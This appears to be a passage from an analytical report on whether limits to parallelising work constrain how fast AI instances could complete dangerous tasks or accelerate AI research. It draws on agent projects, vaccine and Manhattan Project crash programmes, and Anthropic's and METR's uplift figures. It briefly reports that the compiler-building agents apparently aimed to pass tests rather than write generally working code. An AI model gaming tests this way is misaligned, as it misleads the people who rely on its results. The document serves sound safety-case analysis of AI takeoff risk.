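A team can also precompute, which means doing work before the step that needs it. Carlini recommends precomputing summaries of the test results so that agents don't have to recalculate them. In the Fermat run, one agent took just over two hours to finish a step that the project had estimated at weeks, mostly because a proof it had written a few days earlier already contained the hard part. The attack on MinRoot also precomputed, storing a table of roots before the challenge arrived. A team can precompute something only if it knows what it will need and the calculation doesn't depend on information that arrives later.

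The agents in the Fermat run misjudged other steps too. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major part of the proof would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. These estimates came from the agents doing the work, and a developer estimating how long an attacker's steps would take would have less information.

The fourth method is to replace a slow test with a fast one. Carlini's harness had a fast setting that ran a random 1 or 10 per cent of the tests. An agent running 10 per cent of them had a nine in ten chance of missing a bug that affected only one test, so the harness gave different agents different samples. Each agent kept the same sample, so it could notice when a change broke something that had worked before.

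Lean made checking OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper much faster. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that formalising the paper would take a person 132,800 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work, whereas the agents needed 17 hours. The estimate uses a 2005 rule of thumb of 40 hours per page of an undergraduate textbook and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. The difference is enormous, even though the comparison is a rough one between one person's working time and elapsed time on a large computer system.

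Lean can quickly confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of formally proved statements were faithful to the original claims. On Prove2Me, people therefore check a project's main statements and definitions and leave the thousands of intermediate theorems to the agents, which makes the slow human step much shorter but doesn't remove it.

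### Why physical tasks may differ

The compiler project and the Navier–Stokes run both took place entirely on computers. A failed attempt used computing time but no scarce materials, and the agents could try again at once. Both projects also had an exact standard of success. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, argues that compilers suit AI agents partly because a compiler clearly works or doesn't. Lattner found nothing new in the design of Carlini's compiler, and saw several signs that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than write code that works more generally. The Navier–Stokes proof was new mathematics, but a computer could still check it.

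The two cases also give little evidence of how often reorganising a task succeeds, because both are successes that their organisers chose to publish. OpenAI's agents wrote about 170 billion further tokens on other problems, and its announcement includes only one other solution, for the Euler equations. That is weak evidence that the agents failed on the rest, since OpenAI moved agents off the other Millennium problems to work on Navier–Stokes. In both projects, people made the main decisions about how to divide the work, so neither shows that agents would find the same solutions unaided.

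In a laboratory, the slow step is often the test. An attacker would need a simulation that predicts real results well to replace it with a fast one, and someone would first have to check the simulation's predictions against experiments. Starting on guessed inputs multiplies the number of experiments, as in the earlier cell-culture example. Splitting by a reference answer would require working physical samples, which may be as hard to obtain as the finished product. All four methods could still shorten the planning, design and analysis around the experiments.

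## Evidence from crash programmes run by people

Governments and companies have long tried to speed up large physical projects through crash programmes, in which managers spend heavily to finish sooner. The schedules of these programmes are a better guide to the minimum time a task needs than those of ordinary projects, whose managers also try to save money.

### A vaccine in eleven months

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says a vaccine normally takes 10 to 15 years to develop and more than 65 per cent of candidates fail. *Disease X ver1.0*, a May 2020 article by one vaccine team, gives five years as the record at the time. Pfizer and BioNTech began work on a COVID-19 vaccine on 10 January 2020, when Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence. Eleven months later they published trial results showing 95 per cent protection, and the United States began vaccinating people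 on 14 December. Anyone who had treated the five-year record as a minimum would have overestimated the time needed by a factor of more than five.

Vaccine companies usually finish most of one stage before starting the next. Phase 1 trials test safety in a small group, phase 2 trials involve dozens to hundreds of people, and phase 3 trials can involve tens of thousands. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) examines six companies that the US government supported through the programme of that name. Two companies told the auditors they normally work in sequence partly to limit financial risk, because the later stages are especially expensive. In 2020 the companies overlapped stages they would normally have kept apart.

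| Usual order | What companies did in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Finish animal studies, then start human trials | At least half started human trials before finishing certain animal studies |
| Finish a trial phase, review the data, then start the next | They combined phases or ran them at the same time, and one company cut a six-month review to three weeks |
| Show that the vaccine works, then manufacture it on a large scale | They began large-scale manufacturing during the trials |

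The overlap was expensive because a company might make millions of doses of a vaccine that then failed. The US government took on much of this risk. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a review article, puts support for development and advance purchases at more than $18 billion before the trials finished.

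The companies went through the same stages as for any other vaccine, but they saved time by no longer waiting for one stage to justify spending on the next. A factory can make doses without trial results, so an organisation willing to waste the doses can remove that dependency from the task graph. Other dependencies protect patients, such as testing safety in a small group before starting a large trial. All six companies took this precaution, but an attacker would have no reason to. A developer who estimates a minimum time from lawful, cost-conscious projects will therefore include waits that an attacker can skip.

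The eleven months also exclude earlier work. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first trial participant 63 days after settling on its genetic sequence, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. All six companies told GAO that earlier experience with their type of vaccine had helped. One already had more than ten animal safety studies to rely on and judged that it did not need new ones.

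*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) argues that the decisive change in 2020 was organisational, since the main vaccine technologies already existed. But the choice of technology seems to have mattered too. The six companies had similar government backing and used three different technologies. By January 2021, two companies had authorised vaccines, and both had used messenger RNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. The two companies furthest behind were using the only one of the three technologies with a record in licensed vaccines.

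The government backed several vaccine technologies because it could not tell which would work. If each of six candidates had an independent 35 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 92 per cent. The real candidates were not fully independent, because they all trained the immune system to recognise the same viral protein.

### Waiting for infections

Enrolling more people in a vaccine trial shortens the wait for participants to fall ill, even though that wait appears to be the hardest to shorten. Researchers give half the participants the vaccine and half a placebo, then compare how many in each group catch the disease. The comparison requires a certain number of cases, and a larger trial reaches that number sooner.

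Pfizer and BioNTech randomly assigned 43,548 people to the two groups. The main analysis followed about 35,000 who had no sign of earlier infection, and 170 of them fell ill, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Added together, the participants' time under observation came to 4,436 years, an average of about 46 days each. The rate across both groups was therefore r = 170/4,436, or about 0.038 cases per participant per year. If the rate is constant, n participants produce C cases in time

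T = C / (n × r)

The trial counted only cases that began at least seven days after the second dose, which participants received 21 days after the first. These delays add 28 days to the wait, whatever the size of the trial. The table assumes that everyone joins on the same day, but the real trial recruited over more than three months.

| Participants | Wait for 170 cases (days) | Total from first dose (days) |
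|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 463 | 491 |
| 35,000 | 46 | 74 |
| 350,000 | 5 | 33 |

One person would need more than 4,000 years to accumulate the same observation time, but nearly all of it can run in parallel, like repeated attempts at a task. The same is true of many other waits for rare events. If one laboratory needs two years on average to see an unusual result from an experiment, a hundred laboratories running it at the same time may see it within days.

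Enrolling more people could not shorten the interval between doses, which was three weeks for Pfizer's vaccine and four for Moderna's. But Janssen's candidate needed only one dose, so this wait depended on which vaccine a company chose to develop. Immunity also took time to develop, and in the Pfizer trial, Covid-19 cases in the vaccine and placebo groups began to diverge about 12 days after the first dose.

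US regulators also required a median of two months of safety data after the second dose. That takes about 82 days from the first dose, longer than the 74 days that 35,000 participants needed in the example, so recruiting ten times as many people would not have sped up authorisation. The two-month wait was already a compromise, because regulators typically expect at least six months of follow-up for a full licence.

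Some researchers proposed deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for natural infections. According to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, supporters in March 2020 hoped this could replace a phase 3 trial and save months. Others worried that ordinary trials would stall if the virus came under control or volunteers were slow to join. Pfizer's trial, at least, relied on natural infections, which were common enough in late 2020 for it to finish quickly.

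### The Manhattan Project's parallel routes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, took just under three years. *Project Management in Extreme Situations* puts its peak workforce at 130,000 people. When the project began, its managers knew of several possible ways to produce the material for a bomb and had no reliable way to choose between them.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts that the US government initially supported five of these routes, each expected to cost about $100 million. Expert opinion was a poor guide to which ones to drop, since the routes' rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Two routes looked best in December 1941, and less than a year later officials cancelled the production plant for one of them.

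Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes the Manhattan Project managers' reasons for pursuing several methods at once. James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the project, warned in 1942 that anyone who discarded some of the methods might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, wanted to build both whenever one method was good and another promising, because time mattered more than money.

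Groves also overlapped research with construction. In October 1942 he asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for one bomb, and they said they might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The project still skipped the pilot stage and went straight from research to full-scale plants.

By the summer of 1944 the separate routes had reached a dead end. The project had one material without a workable bomb design, and a design without enough of the material it required. Its managers responded by changing how they used the routes:

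- They moved most of the design laboratory's resources to an alternative that had until then been only a backup.
- They revived a production process that they had rejected at the start, and gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant.
- They stopped treating the production processes as rivals and used the output of one to supply another. By April 1945 they had confirmed the best order in which to run three of them.

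The combined process had more sequential steps than any of the three alone, but it produced what none of them had managed separately. The coverage formula does not account for this because it counts only routes that succeed by themselves. A red team that tested each process separately in early 1944 would have seen each one fail and might have concluded that the goal was out of reach.

Combining routes is not always possible. Engineers could connect the Manhattan Project's three uranium enrichment processes without redesigning each one because, according to Lenfle, they yielded the same product at different levels of refinement. The project also had President Roosevelt's full support, almost unlimited resources and the help of the country's largest industrial companies. Thousands of AI instances could compare routes and look for combinations, but they could not supply a factory for each route.

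### When parallel development pays

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), written for the research organisation RAND, examines how many approaches an organisation should pursue at once. It concludes that parallel development is most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance is large, it is very uncertain which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

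His 1961 analysis, which Scherer summarises, illustrates this with a fighter aircraft. Each prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. Tests have a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million to complete. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another 50 months and $100 million. The air force builds k prototypes at once and completes a good one if the tests reveal one.

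The chance that all k designs are poor is 0.6^k. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore 10k + 50 + 50 × 0.6^k, and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6^k. The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month the aircraft takes.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
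| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Developing two prototypes is faster and cheaper than developing one, because the second often saves the air force from completing a poor design. If delay itself costs money, three prototypes are best. After the third, each extra prototype saves less time than the one before.

If prototypes were much cheaper, the air force would want more of them. At $1 million each, the cheapest plan would be to build six, even if delay cost nothing. AI instances could similarly make it cheaper to try an approach when the prototype is a design, a program or a calculation, but they would help less when it is made of metal.

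The project takes at least 40 months however many prototypes the air force builds. Extra prototypes only move the expected time towards that minimum, as in the earlier calculation of when the first of several routes finishes. Nelson's example therefore contains a serial bound that holds. The bound is also fairly tight, since 40 months is only about 30 per cent less than the 58 months expected with one prototype. It holds because the example does not allow the two stages to overlap, whereas the vaccine companies overlapped theirs.

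Scherer objects that Nelson left out the cheaper plan of building one prototype at a time and starting another only if the last was poor. With up to three tries, this plan has an expected cost of $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months on average. Managers who care mostly about money therefore have good reason to work in sequence. The typical duration of past projects partly reflects that preference, which someone in more of a hurry need not share.

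Working in sequence also has a technical advantage when researchers can use what they learn from each attempt in the next. Scherer found that this strengthens the case for trying approaches one after another, though speed still costs extra. Trammell's argument that AI researchers must learn from earlier experiments depends on the same kind of learning. If early attempts reveal little about later ones, cost is the main remaining reason to work in sequence.

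### Where extra effort did not help

Warp Speed shortened development much more than it shortened manufacturing. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, its scientific head, predicted a few hundred million by the end of 2020, which BioCentury describes as too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million.

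GAO traces the problem to shortages of factories, trained staff and materials. At one plant, supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week took 4 to 12 weeks because manufacturers around the world wanted them. The six vaccine programmes also needed many of the same supplies. Parallel projects can lengthen a step that is short for a single project. AI instances that all depend on a few laboratories or suppliers would have the same difficulty.

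The best-known warning against adding workers is Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project delays it further. Frederick Brooks drew it from managing the development of OS/360, the operating system for a family of computers on which IBM had staked its future in 1964. According to Faster Than Normal, a business website, the project ran late, IBM added programmers, and the project fell further behind.

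The Jargon File's *Brooks's Law* explains that the rule holds because the benefit of dividing the work grows at best in proportion to the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating them grows with the square of that number. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred people form 4,950. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* adds that new staff have to learn about the project before they can contribute. Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification".

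OS/360 is a single case, and nobody knows when IBM would have finished with fewer programmers. Later evidence suggests that adding staff usually saves a little time but costs a lot. QSM's *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* reports that large projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average, though they cost more and their quality was worse. Extra staff saved some time on small projects, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. QSM sells software for estimating projects, and its comparison cannot show what would have happened to the same project with a different team.

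An article in Communications of the ACM (2019) argues that Brooks's law merely describes bad management, but defends a different limit. In the studies it draws on, adding staff could shorten a well-run project, but never by more than 25 per cent of the time an optimal plan would take. A project optimally planned for three developers over a year would therefore take at least nine months. If one developer would have needed three years, the greatest possible speedup over that developer is fourfold.

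This looks like a measured serial bound and is the strongest historical evidence for one, but the article presents it as an empirical regularity and does not derive it from steps that must happen in order. The limit may come largely from how people communicate and learn, in which case it need not apply to AI agents. An agent can read a project's files much faster than a new employee can. Agents do have coordination problems, as the programming teams that chose their own subtasks showed, but some of these are less severe with newer models.

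### The bias towards famous successes

The vaccine programme and the Manhattan Project are famous because they succeeded, and OS/360 because it was late, so these cases can't be used to work out how often a crash programme saves time. Scherer acknowledges that there is no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel routes, but sees reason to think the best-known cases are not unusual. One of Scherer's examples is DuPont, which made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and experimented further with five of them.

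The bias is smaller for the individual routes within a programme, because the managers chose them before anyone knew the results. By the end of January 2021, two of Warp Speed's six vaccines had authorisation, three more were in phase 3 trials and one had not reached phase 3. In the Manhattan Project, at least one of the five original routes failed completely and others fell short until the managers combined them. Both programmes succeeded even though many routes were late or failed, because they did not need every route to work.

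How much the bias matters depends on what a developer claims. One fast project disproves a claim that nobody could develop a vaccine in less than five years, however many slow projects have been forgotten. The forgotten failures matter more if the developer claims only that an attacker would probably not finish in time. To support that claim with historical evidence, the developer would need to count unsuccessful crash programmes as well as successful ones.

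## What AI developers' own figures show about research bottlenecks

AI companies are now trying to speed up their own research, and Anthropic has published figures from its effort. The company reports that AI makes its staff several times as productive but has not doubled the pace of AI progress, partly because research also depends on inputs that AI has not multiplied. This is the closest known approximation to a serial bound in a developer's published safety argument.

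The harm in question is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems. Anthropic claims that its models are not yet able to drive such a loop.

### From "very low" risk to "low"

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate its researchers' work. In that part of the report, Anthropic names no bottleneck and sets no limit on how much a model may speed up research. The 16 staff in its survey estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent, or twice the output. Despite these reported gains, Anthropic's best estimate, held with low confidence, was that its models had kept improving at a fairly steady exponential rate for about a year.

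Anthropic applied a more specific test in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A model reaches the threshold of concern if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic counts only the speedup caused by AI, not any that comes from hiring more people or buying more chips.

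One measurement seemed to show a speedup of about that size. Anthropic combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks into a single index of capability. The index had recently grown 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which model Anthropic took as the turning point. The company gave four reasons for not treating this as an AI-driven doubling:

- The researchers behind the gains it could identify said they had made them without significant help from AI.
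- The index reflects help from earlier models, so it cannot show how much Mythos Preview will speed up the development of later ones.
- Higher productivity among staff does not raise the pace of progress by the same factor.
- Several early reports of major research contributions by the model turned out to be smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind.

Anthropic applied the bottleneck premise to its own productivity figures. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic explained that researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that the fourfold gain sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling progress through productivity gains would take roughly ten times as large a gain, or about fortyfold.

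Anthropic has not published its formula relating progress P to uplift U, but these figures allow a rough reconstruction. The simplest formula that fits them is P = U^a, where a is a constant. If U = 40 gives P = 2, then a = log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold uplift then gives P = 4^0.19, or about 1.3, so AI would be making progress only about 30 per cent faster.

Anthropic based its conclusion partly on the bottleneck premise, but the main reason it gave was that, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than it had been for any earlier model.

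Anthropic's confidence fell again in its August 2026 Risk Report. Webull reported that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast, and rated the risk from automated research as low. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as writing that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason was that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

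The August report describes the doubling threshold as a possible early warning, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic is most concerned about a gain equivalent to scaling up AI development by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. The report also introduces a test in which models try to diagnose problems Anthropic's staff have already solved. An unreleased model scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. In its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rated the risk as low.

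### Scarce inputs and serial steps

Anthropic's premise only partly concerns serial steps. Its April argument was mainly about complementary inputs, such as ideas and the computing power to test them, which are much more useful together than apart.

AI research is delayed both by shortages, such as too few chips, and by steps that must wait for earlier results. Anthropic's published figures do not separate these two kinds of delay. A safety case has to separate them, because a shortage ends once someone buys more of whatever is scarce. Suppose a company has ten ideas, and testing each one occupies a whole cluster of chips for a week. With one cluster, the tests take ten weeks. If the tests are independent, ten clusters reduce that to one week. But if each test depends on the result of the one before, they take ten weeks however many clusters the company buys.

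Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) comes closer to a serial bound. It cites Amdahl's law and explains that speeding up one part of a process often just moves the bottleneck elsewhere. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review time became a new constraint.

Human code review may not have remained a bottleneck for long. Anthropic had already introduced an automated reviewer, which it estimated would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the company's code reviews. If so, Anthropic largely removed this step within months of naming it as a bottleneck. A developer can drop a check if it accepts the risk, just as the vaccine companies accepted the risk of starting to manufacture before they had trial results.

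Deciding which research to do is a harder step to remove. Anthropic considers research judgement an area where people still have the advantage, but its own tests suggest that the advantage is shrinking. The company examined 129 sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done at that moment. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

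### METR's review

METR reviewed the part of the February report about automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this.

Much of the criticism concerned the staff survey. Its most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent gave the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent. Five of the 16 employees at first gave higher answers. After Anthropic followed up with those five, four chose the lowest answer and one never answered the question directly. METR thought that following up only with these employees could bias the results towards low risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

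METR also objected that a model might speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. AI systems could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. By Amdahl's law, if choosing the direction takes 5 per cent of researchers' time and AI makes everything else almost instant, researchers could work up to 20 times as fast. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. A human bottleneck can therefore still allow a speedup far above the company's threshold.

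METR accepted the low-risk conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests had found limits to what the model could do, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is ordinary evidence of inability, which does not depend on a bottleneck. METR's review was not fully independent because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Anthropic asked for no redactions.

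### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported in *When AI builds itself* that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated what this implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise one researcher's total effective output. Kwa's calculation is one way to test a strict bottleneck against real figures.

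In Kwa's model, a researcher divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else, such as thinking, designing experiments and writing. The uplift is

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

- **β** is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI.
- **g** is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding.
- **σ** is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of the other work.

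With σ = 0, more code cannot make up for other work at all, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. The formula then becomes

U = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

This is Amdahl's law, with the non-coding share 1 − β as the serial fraction and the coding speedup g in place of the number of instances. If coding takes half of researchers' time, speeding up coding alone can at most double their output.

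Code output cannot more than double either. In this strict case, researchers have no use for more code than their other work can match, so they spend the time saved from coding on that other work. Code output and total output therefore rise by the same factor. But Anthropic reported that code output had risen eightfold, so either the strict model or one of the figures is wrong.

The model could account for an eightfold rise if coding took up more of researchers' time than Kwa assumes. The rise cannot exceed 1/(1 − β), where β is the share of time spent coding, so β must be at least 87.5 per cent. At exactly 87.5 per cent, AI would have to make coding instantaneous, and at 90 per cent it would have to make coding 36 times as fast. Kwa assumes 50 per cent, roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable.

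This rescue would also remove the limit that the bottleneck was meant to set. If total output rises in step with code output, an eightfold rise in code means an eightfold rise in researchers' total output, twice the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

The other way is to argue that the line count overstates the rise in useful code. If coding took half of the time, it would have to do so at least fourfold, so that eight times as many lines contained at most twice as much useful code. Anthropic agrees that the count almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but does not estimate by how much.

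Weaker bottlenecks are easier to reconcile with the figures. The table gives Kwa's results for an eightfold rise in code output when coding originally took half of the time. The last column shows the limit that researchers' uplift approaches as coding becomes instantaneous, which is (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)) for σ below 1.

| σ | Coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift | Limit on uplift |
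|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | none | none | 2 |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 4 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | none |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | none |

Kwa considers a σ below 0.5 unlikely because it would mean that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast and that Anthropic's researchers now spend less than 17 per cent of their time on coding. If σ is at least 0.5, the limit on uplift is at least four, twice the limit in the strict model. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

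The uplift is nearly the same in every row of the table. Researchers could have reached the reported code output with an enormous coding speedup while moving most of their time to other work, or with a speedup of only about five times while spending more time on coding. The effects of coding speed and coding time on the uplift almost cancel when code output rises about 7.4-fold, and the reported figure happens to be close to that.

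### How far the line count can be trusted

Kwa's table treats all code as equally valuable. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. Other problems with the count could lower it further:

- **Verbosity.** AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it used to be, the eightfold rise becomes 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.
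- **Code of little use.** Researchers now produce things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.
- **Poor use of time.** The model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way advances research most. They may instead write more code because it has become more enjoyable. In METR's experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

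Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. The uplift could be higher, because the model assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. By Rush's estimate, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold, which implies an uplift of about 1.6 with σ = 1. The strict bottleneck also becomes much harder to rule out, because the model would then require coding to have taken only 60 per cent of researchers' time instead of 87.5 per cent.

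Ryan Greenblatt had reached a similar figure in April by judgement, without using the line count. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimates the uplift at about 1.55, with low confidence, and thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Part of the disagreement is about what "four times as productive" means. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, or as useful as having four times as many employees, which Greenblatt points out is worth much less. It could also mean that employees would take four times as long to do their current tasks without AI, although they might never have attempted many of those tasks without it. Anthropic's system card does not give the wording of the survey question.

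### How much uplift would double progress

Even a large uplift might not double the pace of AI progress, because computing power matters too. Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed of AI research is

R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is researcher uplift and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If computing power stays the same, doubling the speed of research requires L = 2^(1/0.55), which is about 3.5. Kwa uses this figure and thinks uplift could reach it within about a year.

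By Greenblatt's estimate, doubling the rate of overall AI progress takes a larger uplift than doubling the rate of progress in methods alone. He attributes about two-thirds of progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, which faster research does not speed up. If methods improve R times as fast, overall progress is 2R/3 + 1/3 times as fast. Doubling it therefore requires R = 2.5, which takes an uplift of about 5.3.

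These results depend heavily on the exponent for labour. Greenblatt also considers values of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, with the exponent for computing power changing to match.

| Exponent for labour | Uplift needed to double research speed | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |

None of these values is close to the fortyfold uplift that Anthropic's April statement implies. According to Greenblatt, a forecasting model by the research group AI Futures Project implies an uplift of about eightfold. He suspects that Anthropic may be using a less conservative model of its own, and asks the company to publish it or let outsiders review it.

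Both outside estimates of uplift still support Anthropic's conclusion that AI had not doubled progress. Greenblatt's formula gives overall progress about 1.5 times as fast with Kwa's figure of 2.83, and about 1.2 times as fast with Greenblatt's own 1.55. But the margin is much smaller than Anthropic suggested. If staff really were four times as productive, meaning that they worked four times as fast, progress would be 1.75 times as fast, which is close to double.

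Greenblatt's formula also has no ceiling. Each further increase in uplift adds less to the speedup than the one before, but enough uplift will produce any speedup. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of up to about thirtyfold, so it cannot rule out a ceiling beyond that. Within that range, scarce computing power slows research without capping its speed, so a developer whose safety case relies on that scarcity has to keep measuring how much uplift the models provide.

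The threshold may also be reached late, because it doesn't count growth in computing power. Kwa notes that AI companies' computing power is roughly tripling each year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would be moving about five times as fast as at the start. AI would account for only a factor of two of that speedup, just enough to reach the threshold.

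### A ceiling that rises

Trammell does propose a ceiling, but one that moves. Economists' standard models of research assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by a fixed proportion, however many there already are. Trammell argues that at any given time a field can use only so many researchers at once:

effective research = min(raw research inputs, parallelization technology)

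Parallelization technology is Trammell's term for the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software for running teams of AI agents is one example. Suppose a field's current methods can make use of at most 1,000 researchers. A company with 10,000 equally good AI researchers will then progress no faster than one with 1,000. If better coordination methods double this limit every year, the company will be able to use 8,000 of its researchers after three years.

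What happens once AI systems can do all the research depends on how quickly the limit rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- **It rises at least as fast as effective research inputs.** The limit never matters, and progress accelerates as the standard models predict.
- **It rises faster than the technology being researched, but more slowly than research inputs.** Progress still accelerates without end, but less quickly.
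- **It rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may make progress permanently faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Past rates of progress cannot show which case applies. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to coordinate them, so the limit has seldom had any effect that economists could measure.

Part of the limit comes from the sequential computations inside each experiment. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. The rest comes from coordination, where Trammell expects AI researchers to have a large initial advantage over people. New instances can start with the same knowledge as existing ones and share code and experiment records without years of training. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore cause a sharp, one-time rise in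 the limit.

Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers could see at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. The AutoScientists experiment, in which nine agents outperformed one at a similar problem, was a small step toward such a measurement. For a safety case, any result would need an expiry date, because a limit measured with one year's tools could be too low for the next year's.

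### Signs of faster progress

Measures of capability suggest that AI progress has sped up. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that the length of task models can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, down from seven. According to thezvi, the August report puts Mythos several months ahead of the earlier trend on Anthropic's own capability index, though Anthropic believes AI did not cause the jump.

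Neither measure separates AI's contribution from that of human ideas or additional chips, so neither shows whether Anthropic has passed its threshold. Both are still evidence against assuming that bottlenecks will keep AI progress near its earlier pace.

Forecasts depend heavily on how much AI already speeds up research. Greenblatt's median estimate in the Redwood Research post was that AI would match people at AI research in about five years. He would cut this to about two and a half years if he came to believe AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast.

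Fields that depend on physical work seem to have gained less so far. thezvi summarises what Anthropic found when it looked at other technologies for the August report. One person Anthropic interviewed thought AI had sped up robotics research by about 10 per cent. In biotechnology, language models had not yet shortened development much, partly because of physical bottlenecks and partly because developers had not rethought how they work. Developers could remove the second obstacle even if experiments took just as long.

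## When a limit on speed supports a claim of safety

Suppose a developer correctly finds that one instance would need 20 months for a dangerous task, that a tenth of that time, or two months, goes on serial steps, and that an attacker cannot shorten or avoid those steps. A team of 1,000 instances would need two months and about 13 hours, and no larger team could finish in less than two months.

The developer has then shown only that the harm cannot happen in the first two months. That delay may prevent the harm or make almost no difference to it, depending on whether the harm has to happen quickly, adds up over time, or needs only one success at any date.

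### Harm that has to happen quickly

A serial bound works best against an attacker with a deadline. Suppose an attacker wants to exploit a software flaw that the maker will repair within a month. If writing the exploit takes at least two months, the attack fails even if nobody notices the attempt.

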